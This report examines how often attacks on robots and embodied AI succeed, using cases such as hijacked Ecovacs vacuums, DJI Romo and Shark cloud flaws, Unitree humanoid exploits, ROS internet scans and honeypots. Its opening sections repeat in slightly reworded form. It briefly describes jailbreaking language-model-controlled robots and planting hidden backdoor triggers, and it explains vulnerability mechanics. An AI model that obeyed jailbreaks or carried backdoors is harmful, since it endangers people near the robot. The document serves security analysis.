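# How often attacks on deployed robots and embodied AI succeed, and why so little is known

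## What has to be counted

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot vacuum, a delivery robot, a driverless taxi, a drone or a humanoid. Unlike chatbots, these machines can collide with people, and they often carry cameras and microphones into homes and workplaces, which gives outsiders reasons to interfere with them. Anyone judging whether the machines are safe to use needs a figure for how often that interference succeeds.

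The term "embodied AI" is loosely defined. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where classical robotics meets AI agents, and admit that the label is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from older robots. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, use a stricter definition, which requires a system to have learned its behaviour and to run a continuous loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Under that definition, a factory arm that repeats a fixed program is a robot but not embodied AI. The distinction matters less for counting attacks than for engineering, because an intruder on the factory network can stop an arm whether or not it counts as embodied AI.

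### Routes of attack

Many robots take commands, maps and software updates from the manufacturer's servers. Someone who breaks into a robot's software or into those servers may be able to steer the robot, switch it off or watch through its cameras. One flaw in the servers can expose a whole fleet.

An attacker can also deceive the sensors without touching the software. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, gives the example of small changes to what a camera sees, which can make a driving system misread a stop sign. Laser pulses can similarly deceive lidar, the sensor that measures distance with light. Radio jamming drowns out satellite positioning or the link to a drone's pilot, and spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one.

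Newer robots often use a language model to turn spoken or written requests into plans, so an attacker can target them through those requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to break its safety rules, and Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers jailbroke commercially available four-legged robots. Before a robot reaches its buyer, someone with access to the training data or the model files can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen phrase or object triggers it.

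A count of attacks also has to include physical assault and obstruction, such as kicking or shoving a robot, covering its sensors or standing in its way. These attacks need no technical skill, and they get little space in the AI security literature. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve places where an attacker can enter a robot's control loop, but it does not name shoving among them.

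The survey by Liu and colleagues classifies each attack by the first boundary the attacker crossed, which is useful for avoiding double counting because a single attack may pass through several parts of a system before anything moves. If a robot correctly reads a malicious sentence on a poster but wrongly treats it as an order, the attack entered through the text in the scene, whereas an attack that uses a printed pattern to corrupt the image itself entered through the sensor. Both could end in the same collision, so sorting attacks by outcome would hide which defence had failed.

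### Flaws, demonstrations, attempts and successes

Reports about hacked robots tend not to distinguish between four things. A vulnerability is a flaw that would let an attacker in, whether or not anyone has used it. A demonstration shows that the flaw can be exploited, typically on a researcher's own machine. An attack attempt is a deliberate act by an unauthorised person to make a robot misbehave, stop or leak data. A successful attack is an attempt that has the effect the attacker wanted, even if nobody is harmed. The rate that matters for safety concerns successful attacks on deployed robots, meaning robots in ordinary use by their owner or operator, outside a laboratory, contest or agreed security test.

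The nearest official definitions come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used against real targets. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning the internet for weak machines, security research and published proofs of concept don't qualify. Malicious code that runs on a honeypot, a decoy system that records who attacks it, counts only as an attempt because the target isn't real.

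These distinctions are good, but the catalogue built on them can't supply an attack rate. CISA counts both attempted and successful exploitation as "active exploitation", so an entry doesn't establish that an attack succeeded. Each entry also represents a flaw, regardless of how many times it has been attacked. And because the test depends on malicious code, it excludes physical attacks such as tipping over a delivery robot.

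### Three hard cases

An owner who deliberately prompts his own robot dog to ignore its safety rules isn't attacking it, even if it then does something its maker forbade, because he is entitled to control it. If he uses it to injure a neighbour, a safety estimate has to count the injury, but as misuse by an owner, since better protection against intruders would not prevent it. A robotaxi passenger who tampers with the car does count as an attacker, because the operator has given him permission only to ride.

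Knowing who owns a robot isn't always enough to decide whether an act counts as an attack. TechRadar's *DIY hack exposes massive flaw in DJI Romo vacuums* mentions an engineer who blocked his iLife A11 vacuum from sending data to its manufacturer. The company disabled the vacuum remotely, and he modified it to get it working again. The company might well record this as tampering, but he attacked nobody. The shutdown is harder to classify, because the company deliberately stopped a robot in daily use against its owner's wishes. Treating the manufacturer as authorised excludes the shutdown from the count, but this is a convention, and an owner might reasonably object to it.

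A pedestrian who blocks a robotaxi for fun is easier to classify as an attacker, though the label is less comfortable. In July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel was urging people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars. In its video, according to Fortune (2023), the group told viewers to make sure the car was empty and said that "it's really fun and anyone can do it". The group objected to driverless cars blocking buses and emergency vehicles, while some of its imitators presumably wanted to see what would happen. Whatever the motive, an unauthorised person set out to stop a deployed vehicle, and the attack succeeded if the vehicle stopped. Somebody who crosses the road without thinking about the car has not attempted an attack, even if the car brakes just as hard.

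If pranks are included, an attack rate for robotaxis could consist almost entirely of harmless obstruction, and a reader who pictures hackers will badly misjudge the danger. This is a reason to report the rate separately for each route of attack. Leaving pranks out would be worse, because a stalled car can block an ambulance whatever made it stall, and I think most safety engineers would agree.

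## What has to be counted

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot vacuum, a delivery robot, a driverless taxi, a drone or a humanoid. Unlike a chatbot, it can run into people, and it often carries cameras and microphones into homes and workplaces, so outsiders have reasons to interfere with it. Anyone judging whether these machines are safe to use needs to know how often this interference succeeds.

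Definitions of embodied AI vary. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where classical robotics meets AI agents, and admit that the label is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from older robots. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, use a stricter definition, which requires a system to have learned its behaviour and to run a continuous loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. By that definition, a factory arm that repeats a fixed program is a robot but not embodied AI. The distinction matters less for counting attacks than for engineering, because an intruder on the factory network may be able to stop either kind of arm.

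### Routes of attack

Many robots take commands, maps and software updates from the manufacturer's servers. Someone who breaks into a robot's software or into those servers may be able to steer the robot, switch it off or watch through its cameras. One flaw in the servers can expose a whole fleet.

An attacker can also deceive the sensors without touching the software. Small changes to what a camera sees can make a driving system misread a stop sign, an example from *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers. Laser pulses can similarly deceive lidar, which measures distance with light. Radio interference can drown out satellite positioning or the link to a drone's pilot (jamming), or replace the real signal with a false one (spoofing).

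Some newer robots use a language model to turn spoken or written requests into plans, so attackers can target them with words. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model past its safety rules, and Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that commercially available four-legged robots are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Tampering can also happen before the robot reaches its buyer. Someone with access to the training data or the model files can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen phrase or object triggers it.

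The count also has to include physical assault and obstruction, such as kicking a robot, covering its sensor or standing in its way. These attacks need no technical skill, and they get little space in the AI security literature. For example, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve places where an attacker can enter a robot's control loop, but has no separate category for pushing the robot over.

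In their survey, Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first boundary the attacker crossed. This is a useful rule for avoiding double counting, because a single attack may pass through several parts of a system before anything moves. If a robot correctly reads a malicious sentence on a poster but wrongly treats it as an order, the attack entered through the text in the scene. If a printed pattern corrupts the image, the attack entered through the sensor. Either attack could end in the same collision, so sorting attacks by outcome would hide which defence had failed.

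### Flaws, demonstrations, attempts and successes

Reports about hacked robots tend to confuse vulnerabilities, demonstrations, attack attempts and successful attacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that would let an attacker in, whether or not anyone has used it. A demonstration shows that the flaw works, typically on a researcher's own machine. An attack attempt is an unauthorised person's deliberate effort to make a robot misbehave, stop or leak data. A successful attack is an attempt that produces the effect the attacker wanted, whether or not anyone is harmed. For safety, the rate that matters is the rate of successful attacks on deployed robots, meaning robots in ordinary use by their owner or operator, outside a laboratory, a contest or an agreed security test.

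The nearest official definitions come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used against real targets. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning the internet for weak machines, security research and proofs of concept don't qualify. Code that runs on a honeypot, a decoy system that records who tries to attack it, counts only as an attempt because the attacker gets nothing real.

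These distinctions are useful, but we can't calculate an attack rate from the catalogue. CISA counts both attempted and successful exploitation as "active exploitation", so an entry doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Each entry describes a flaw and doesn't record how many times it was attacked. The catalogue also leaves out acts such as tipping over a delivery robot, because its test requires malicious code.

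### Three hard cases

Suppose an owner gets his robot dog to ignore its safety rules by talking to it. He does this deliberately, and the robot does something its maker forbade, but this isn't an attack on the robot because he is entitled to control it. If he then uses it to injure a neighbour, a safety estimate has to count the injury under misuse by owners, since better protection against intruders wouldn't prevent it. A robotaxi passenger who tampers with the car does count as an attacker, because the operator has only given him permission to ride.

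Knowing who owns a robot doesn't always settle whether an act counts as an attack. TechRadar's *DIY hack exposes massive flaw in DJI Romo vacuums* mentions an engineer who blocked his iLife A11 vacuum from sending data to its manufacturer. The company disabled the machine remotely, and he got it working again by modifying it. The company might well record this as tampering, but the owner attacked nobody. The shutdown is harder to classify, because the company deliberately stopped a robot that its owner wanted to use. Treating the manufacturer as authorised keeps the shutdown out of the count, but this is a convention, and an owner might reasonably object.

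A pedestrian who blocks a robotaxi for fun is easier to classify. In July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel urged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars. According to Fortune (2023), the group told viewers in its video to make sure the car was empty and said that it was "really fun and anyone can do it". The group objected to the cars blocking buses and emergency vehicles, while some of its imitators presumably just wanted to see what would happen. Both count as attackers because they set out to stop a deployed vehicle without authorisation, and the attack succeeded if the vehicle stopped. A pedestrian who makes a car brake just by crossing the road doesn't count, because they weren't trying to stop it.

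If pranks are counted, an attack rate for robotaxis could consist almost entirely of harmless obstruction, and readers who assume it measures hacking will misjudge the danger. That is a reason to report a separate rate for each route of attack, but not to leave pranks out, because a stalled car can block an ambulance whatever made it stall.

The hardest case to count is accidental access to strangers' machines. In February 2026 Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* described how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. The credentials for his own machine also gave him access to the camera feeds, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. He reported the problem to the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI. Fortune (2026) wrote that he had accidentally commandeered "a global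 surveillance network", and a reader skimming for incidents could easily count this as 7,000 successful attacks.

He meant to steer his own robot, so the entry doesn't count as an attempt. Anything he did after the discovery is harder to classify, because looking through a stranger's camera, even to confirm the flaw, would be deliberate and without the owner's permission. It seems best to follow CISA's exclusion of research and count good-faith testing as a demonstration if it ends in a report to the maker. The drawback is that the classification then depends on what a person intended to do with the access, which a server log doesn't record.

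Sims, in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, summarises a letter in which DJI claimed that very few users had exploited the flaw and that nearly all of them were security researchers. If the wording is accurate, a few people with no research purpose also used the flaw on deployed robots. They would belong in the count, but no figure is given for them.

### From attempts to harm

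Four quantities connect these definitions to a safety estimate. Let *a* be the number of attempts per robot-year, where a robot-year is one robot in use for one year. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *h* the chance that a success causes physical harm, and *d* the share of successes that somebody notices, recognises as attacks and makes public. Then:

- attack rate = a × s
- harm rate = a × s × h
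- rate of publicly visible attacks = a × s × d

The first line has a long-standing counterpart in information security. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from an industry consortium, derives the frequency of losses from the frequency of hostile or careless acts and the probability that such an act does damage. A failed attack on a web server raises the frequency of acts but not of losses. The standard's term for this probability of damage is "vulnerability", which in robot security means a flaw one can find and patch.

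A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots has a = 0.5, s = 0.02, h = 0.02 and d = 0.1. None of these values comes from data.

| Quantity | Calculation | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 × 0.5 | 500 |
| Successful attacks | 500 × 0.02 | 10 |
| Physical harms | 10 × 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Visible cases | 10 × 0.1 | 1 |

The fleet suffers ten successful attacks a year and one harm every five years on average, while the public hears of one case a year. The public would also hear of one case a year if there were one successful attack and it always became public, or if there were a hundred and 1% became public, so we can't work out the number of successful attacks from the public cases alone.

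The product *a* × *s* depends less on how attempts are counted than either factor does. If a program tries a thousand passwords on one robot and the last one works, an analyst may record one attempt with one success or a thousand attempts with one success. Both give the same rate of successful attacks. But if *a* comes from a source that counts every password and *s* from an experiment that counts whole break-ins, the product can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

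Pooling the routes causes a different problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 495 of the fleet's 500 attempts are automated password guesses, of which 5 work, and that the other 5 are people standing in the robot's path, all of whom stop it. The overall *s* is still 0.02, but it is about 0.01 for the password guesses and 1 for the people blocking the robot. Calculating a × s separately for each route and then adding the results avoids this problem.

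*a* can also change while the machine stays the same. A popular video about traffic cones, for example, can raise it within days. The Open Group breaks *a* down further, into how often a potential attacker comes into contact with the target and how likely he is then to act, which depends on what he expects to gain, how much effort it will take and how likely he is to get caught.

### Why harm and visibility go together

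*h* and *d* are not independent. An injury brings in doctors, police and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas a vacuum that streams video to a stranger may go on cleaning as usual. The simpler arithmetic of The Open Group's standard, which assumes that its own factors are independent, would therefore not work here.

Suppose the invented fleet still has ten successful attacks a year and an overall *d* of 0.1, but 90% of harmful attacks become public. The 0.2 harmful attacks a year then produce 0.18 public cases. The other 0.82 come from the 9.8 harmless attacks, so only about 8% of those become public. Harm therefore occurs in 18% of public cases but only 2% of all successful attacks. An analyst who estimates *h* from the news gets a figure nine times too high, and multiplying it by a correct attack rate gives 1.8 harms a year instead of 0.2.

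The same news gives a much better count of harms, since 0.18 is close to 0.2. Public records are therefore a better guide to serious injuries than to attacks in general.

### Which factors have direct evidence

Published numbers are most plentiful for *s*, and they come from experiments. For example, *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 50% or more for attacks on robot control models. The definition of success behind such a figure needs checking before the figure goes into the chain. Huang and colleagues argue that an attack that only stalls a robot may not violate safety, and they count a success only when the robot breaks a safety limit, such as its minimum distance from a person. Their rate therefore already includes part of what *h* is meant to measure, and multiplying it by a separate *h* would count that part twice.

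The volume of research doesn't measure *a*. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack records and found them concentrated on perception and on the interfaces that turn decisions into actions. They warn that such counts reflect researchers' attention, not the probability of attack in the real world. Honeypots record real attempts, but they are decoys with no robot-years of ordinary use, so their logs can't be converted directly into attempts per robot-year.

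Confirmed cases give a direct estimate of *a* × *s* × *d* if the exposure is also known, meaning the robot-years, trips or miles over which the cases occurred. Because *d* can't exceed 1, the attack rate is at least as high as this visible rate. The same cases can be used to estimate *h*, with the upward bias just described. There is no comparable source for *d*, because measuring it takes a full count of successful attacks, including those nobody noticed, and anyone with that count would already know the attack rate.

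## Remote takeovers: known cases, internet scans and decoy robots

Confirmed cases are the most direct evidence of successful attacks. A case counts here only if the robot was in ordinary use, the attacker had no permission, someone other than the attacker observed the effect, and a named source vouches for the account. Requiring an observer excludes boasts and anonymous videos, but also most spying, since the owner may notice nothing.

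### The Ecovacs takeovers

In May 2024, strangers took control of robot vacuums in several American homes. According to Android Authority, all were Deebot X2s, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. A report by ABC News in Australia made the cases widely known that October.

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his robot vacuum make a noise like "a broken-up radio signal" (Gizmodo, *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs*). In the Ecovacs app, he saw that someone outside his household was using the vacuum's live camera and remote control (Malwarebytes, *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners*, 2024). He took it for a glitch and rebooted the machine, but the noise came back, now sounding like a teenager yelling racial slurs. He then switched the vacuum off, according to Digital Trends.

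Swenson moved the robot to his garage because he worried that its camera could have caught his children undressed. On the same day, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, hackers made another Deebot X2 chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles while they shouted abuse through its speaker. Five days later, hackers used one in El Paso to shout slurs at its owners until they unplugged it.

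All three cases pass because the owners saw or heard their machines doing what a stranger wanted, and ABC vouches for the accounts. Three is a minimum, since ABC called the total number of hacked Ecovacs devices "unclear". The cases are better evidence about harassment than about spying, because the intruders wanted attention. Someone who only wanted to look through the camera could have used the same access silently, and Swenson would have had no reason to open the app.

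OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) reports that Ecovacs blamed the intrusion on credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. The source is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. If the company was right, the intruder logged in with a genuine password, and Ecovacs's servers probably recorded something close to a normal session by the owner.

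This explanation may be incomplete. Security researchers had already warned Ecovacs about serious flaws in its robots and their app, as Android Authority notes. ABC had also taken control of a nearby Ecovacs robot over Bluetooth in an earlier experiment. In January 2025 CISA, a US government agency, published an advisory titled *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities*. None of this establishes how the intruders got in. All the affected machines were X2s, which is mild evidence of a weakness in that model, since owners of other Ecovacs robots presumably reuse passwords just as often. But the intruders may have preferred a robot with a camera and a speaker.

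How the attackers got in doesn't change the count of past attacks, but it affects what attacks to expect next. A patch can fix a flaw in the X2, but it wouldn't stop credential stuffing, which works on any account whose owner reuses a password.

Even this well-documented case is easy to miscount. The OECD entry dates from January 2025 and describes one man's vacuum, so an analyst who relied on it would record one case in 2025 instead of at least three in May 2024. The three attacks also may not have been independent. The same model misbehaved in the same way in three cities within about a week, which suggests one person or group. They still count as three attacked robots, but for a forecast they are closer to one event, because the number of victims depended on how long the intruders kept going.

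The takeover rate depends on which robots are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans used 100,000 Deebot X2s and 10 million robot vacuums of all kinds throughout 2024. Three takeovers would be 3 per 100,000 robot-years for the X2 but only 0.03 per 100,000 for all robot vacuums. An analyst who chose the X2 because it made the news, then applied its rate to every vacuum, would overstate the danger a hundredfold. Dividing by all vacuums would understate the danger if attacks on other brands went unreported.

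### Access without an attack

Sammy Azdoufal's access to DJI Romo vacuums in February 2026 involved far more robots, but it fails the rule because he set out to control only his own. It still shows how one login can give access to a whole fleet. Romo vacuums communicate with DJI's servers through MQTT, a protocol in which each device publishes messages under named topics and a central broker passes them to subscribers. DJI's broker checked whether a client had a valid login but didn't restrict which topics it could read (DroneXL, 2026), so Azdoufal received everyone's messages when he used the login token from his own vacuum.

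His program collected more than 100,000 of them in nine minutes. From Barcelona, he could pick out a vacuum by its serial number, see that it was cleaning with its battery at 80%, and produce a floor plan of the home. The encrypted connection DJI pointed to didn't prevent this, because encryption protects data on its way to the server, and the server was sending him the data.

DroneXL reports roughly 7,000 robots, while SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports 6,700. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and also appeared in his results, which may explain why the title of Sims's article refers to more than 10,000 devices. All these figures count machines that one person could reach, not attacks.

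Somebody else could have used the flaw before DJI closed it. DJI states in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January and that two independent researchers then reported it. It describes the activity it observed as "primarily related to security researchers' testing" and says it found no evidence that user data was misused. The word "primarily" does not rule out other activity, and neither did the letter that Sims summarised.

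DJI's early assurances were also wrong. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw. About thirty minutes later (the timing is from Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*), Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of robots were still reporting to him, including the journalist's own review unit. DJI issued patches on 8 and 10 February, and according to DroneXL, the flaw persisted because the first patch hadn't reached all of the company's servers. This doesn't make DJI's later statement false, but it is a reason not to treat a manufacturer's denial as a measurement showing that no attacks occurred.

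A similar flaw in Shark vacuums affected many more machines. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate, a file that identified it to the Amazon cloud service where the manufacturer, SharkNinja, ran its servers. SharkNinja had not restricted each certificate to the vacuum it identified. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, anyone who extracted a certificate from one Shark could send commands to others in the same Amazon region, and those vacuums would run them with full control of the machine.

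The researcher who found this, known as tokay0, took over only vacuums he had bought. He also watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of the machines with those numbers replied to a command probe. The replies show that these machines were online, not that anyone had taken them over.

SharkNinja patched its servers on 20 July 2026, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). Tokay0 had reported the flaw on 1 March, so it stayed open for at least 141 days. If all 673,816 responding robots were in use throughout, they were exposed for about 260,000 robot-years in total (673,816 × 141 ÷ 365). *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

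The lack of reports over that much use is some evidence that conspicuous attacks are rare, but hardly any evidence that spying is. If strangers had been driving large numbers of Shark vacuums around people's homes, owners would probably have complained and the press would have reported it.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

Researchers have also found ways to take over walking robots, which could do more physical damage than a vacuum. In 2025 the robot-security firm Alias Robotics and two outside researchers examined the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes how an attacker within Bluetooth range could hide a command in the Wi-Fi name or password sent to the robot during set-up. The robot ran the command with full privileges. Unitree encrypted these messages, but it used the same key for every G1, as well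 as for its H1 and R1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs.

A robot security firm carried out this security assessment, and the team told the manufacturer before publishing. The team also ran an AI hacking agent on the robot to look for ways into Unitree's servers. The servers refused anonymous logins, and for ethical reasons the team didn't try the credentials it had recovered. This work shows that an attack is possible, but doesn't estimate how many people have tried one on a stranger's robot.

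The same assessment found that the G1 sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. The researchers call the robot a "trojan horse", but these transfers aren't an attack under the convention that treats the manufacturer as authorised. They suspected that the robot could also send out audio and video, but acknowledge that their limited inspection didn't confirm it.

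In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another attack on the G1 EDU, a separate version of the humanoid. It used a Unitree cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker nearby could connect over Bluetooth and exploit another bug to control the computer that moves the robot. Laflamme called the attack "wormable", meaning that one hijacked robot could infect others.

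A worm could infect a whole fleet of humanoids without further work from the attacker. Laflamme tested one on two robots in the same room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The test showed that the infection can pass from one robot to another, but not how quickly it would spread among robots that are rarely within Bluetooth range of each other. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, which broke the demonstrated attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree also released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked the fix himself.

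Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, seems to have had an even simpler weakness. According to an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, which Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without a login, steer it and trigger the emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network lock out the real operator. INCIBE listed no fix, so the robot may still be vulnerable, but a reported flaw does not show that an attack took place.

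| Case | Malicious? | Deployed? | Effect confirmed? | Number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs Deebot X2, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by owners | At least 3 taken over |
| DJI Romo, February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, access shown to a journalist | About 6,700 within reach |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | No | No, researcher's own | Yes, on his own robots | 2 tested; 673,816 others replied to a probe |
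| Unitree robots, 2025 | No | No | Yes, in a security assessment | More than one G1 examined |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | No | No | Yes, in a demonstration | 2 tested |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, 2026 | No | No | Advisory only | None reported taken over |

Only the three Ecovacs takeovers meet the rule, but the near-cases affect how to interpret that count. If a malicious person had found the Shark flaw first and used it on every robot that would respond, there would have been more than 200,000 takeovers for each Ecovacs case. An average attack rate could therefore depend mostly on rare fleet-wide attacks, and a few years without one would be little help in estimating it.

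### Scanning the internet for robots

Some robots can be reached directly, without going through a manufacturer's cloud. Researchers can count these by scanning the internet, and the best-studied group is robots running the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that lets the programs inside a robot exchange data and commands. In its first version, ROS 1, a central program called the master keeps track of the others. By default, the master accepts connections and commands from anyone who can reach it, because the designers of ROS built it for research and left out security.

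DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched for exposed masters three times between December 2017 and January 2018. Each scan worked in four steps:

1. A program tried about 3.7 billion internet addresses on port 11311, the numbered channel on which a ROS master normally listens.
2. It tried the responding addresses again on a port that is normally closed, because some networks answer on every port to confuse scanners.
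3. It sent the remaining addresses a simple web request. A ROS master replies with a particular error code, which rules out most other software.
4. It asked each confirmed master for the names of its data streams and settings, without reading the streams or sending any movement commands.

A stream called "camera_info" suggests that a host has a camera, and one called "gazebo" suggests that it runs a popular robot simulator. The scans found 144, 122 and 102 hosts, across 28 countries. More than 70% had addresses belonging to universities or other research institutions. The researchers were surprised to find two of their own robots among the hosts, a drone and a two-armed Baxter, neither of which they had meant to put online.

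To test whether an open master gives control of a robot, the researchers got permission from a research group at another US university, then read the camera on the group's robot and moved the robot. This is good evidence that an exposed host can leave a robot open to remote control, although they tested only one machine.

Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the exercise six years later in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*. Their three scans between September and November 2023 found 202, 196 and 185 hosts, an average of 194, which was nearly 60% above the earlier figure. Cleaning robots, which were absent from the earlier results, accounted for about 57 hosts per scan. Without them the average was about 137, only 12% above the earlier figure. Research institutions no longer accounted for most of the addresses, as their share had fallen to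 about 35%.

Of the 194 hosts, about 31 per scan were simulations. Chen and colleagues classed the other 164 as likely physical because they found no signs of a simulator, which is weaker evidence than seeing a machine move. About 10 of these looked like autonomous vehicles and 8 like drones, while half did not fit any robot type.

A single scan also misses hosts that come and go. Over the three scans, 61 hosts appeared every time, 80 appeared twice and 240 appeared only once, for a total of 381, nearly twice the average for one scan. DeMarinis and colleagues had also noticed that many robots came online for only hours or days. Some of the 240 may be machines already counted under another address, since home connections often change addresses, so 381 may overstate the number of distinct robots. The average is more useful for calculating robot-years, because a scan tries each address about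 once and so approximates the number online at a typical moment. On that reasoning, roughly 164 likely physical robots running ROS 1 were open to anyone at any given time in late 2023.

Such scans miss far more robots than they find. Chen and colleagues did not scan for ROS 2, the newer version, which has no master and uses a different protocol. A scan of one port also misses robots that are behind a home router or company firewall, listen on another port or don't use ROS. DeMarinis and colleagues ran a separate scan for Rosbridge, which connects ROS to web applications, and found 15 more hosts. For industrial robots, they cite an earlier survey of experts, 30% of whom had robots accessible from the internet.

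The largest group missing from the internet scans is robots that outsiders can reach through a manufacturer's servers. The Romo and Shark flaws gave access to vacuums without needing an open port on the home network. In the one Amazon region that tokay0 watched, 673,816 Sharks replied to his probe, compared with about 57 cleaning robots in an average scan of the whole IPv4 internet. The ROS count is a reasonable measure of one careless configuration, but it understates the number of robots open to remote attack by several orders of magnitude.

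### What the decoy robots recorded

To check whether anyone was trying to use exposed robots, DeMarinis and colleagues set up one machine that listened on the ROS port and logged every connection. The only connection it logged came from their own scan. They considered this result far from conclusive because they had used only one machine.

Chen and colleagues set up 38 honeypots on cloud servers rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft around the world. On each server they ran two copies of a ROS tutorial, one for ROS 1 and one for ROS 2, in which one program sends a short text every second and another receives it. They recorded everything that arrived on the ROS ports from November to December 2023.

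The decoys received more than 4,000 packets, the small units in which data travels over a network, from over 220 addresses, or about 2.8 packets per decoy per day. Over 400 packets apparently came from searches for Windows remote desktops, and Chen and colleagues couldn't determine whether these were attacks. One visitor tried to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in server software, and then requested a long series of web pages. Others tried to log in over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. Practically every machine on the internet receives such traffic, not just robots.

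None of the packets sent to the ROS 1 decoys contained the kind of message needed to talk to a ROS master. The ROS 2 decoys received messages meant for robots, but most came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and one came from the Technical University of Denmark. Chen and colleagues therefore found no malicious scans aimed at ROS. Counting every packet as an attempt would give about 1,000 attempts per robot-year, but nearly all of those packets were aimed at something other than ROS.

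Seeing no attempts in an experiment of this size is weak evidence that attempts are rare. At 2.8 packets a day, 4,000 packets correspond to about 1,400 decoy-days, or roughly 3.9 decoy-years. If attempts arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per decoy per year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3.9*r*), which falls below 5% only when *r* exceeds about 0.77. Even if the decoys had been perfect stand-ins for robots, the experiment could not have ruled out an average of one attempt per robot every two years, because that rate would still have left a 14% chance of seeing none.

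The decoys were also far from perfect stand-ins for real robots. An attacker who asked one for its data streams would have found a tutorial with no camera, wheels or arms, hosted at a cloud company's address, and would have had little reason to stay. Someone with a grudge against a particular warehouse or household wouldn't have attacked a rented server. The decoys also had no Bluetooth for a passer-by to connect to, and they weren't registered with DJI, SharkNinja or Ecovacs. They wouldn't have recorded any of the attacks or demonstrations in the table above.

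The decoys also ran nearly three years ago. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. If so, attempts may have become more common since 2023, even on robots whose software hasn't changed.

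### More convincing decoys

Researchers have tried to build decoys that look more like real robots. HoneyBot, a prototype from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a small wheeled robot that carries out safe commands and only pretends to carry out dangerous ones. If a command would cause a crash, the robot stays still and sends back fake sensor readings so that the attacker believes the command worked.

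In *On Evaluating the Effectiveness of the HoneyBot*, Irvene, Formby and Beyah (2019) tested whether people would notice when the robot switched to simulation. Forty volunteers drove it through a maze from a web page. Danger signs marked shortcuts, and driving through one triggered the switch without the driver's knowledge. Fourteen people took a shortcut. On average, they rated the accuracy of the sensor readings after the switch at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.58 from all 40 volunteers for the whole experiment. Irvene and colleagues concluded that users couldn't tell the difference.

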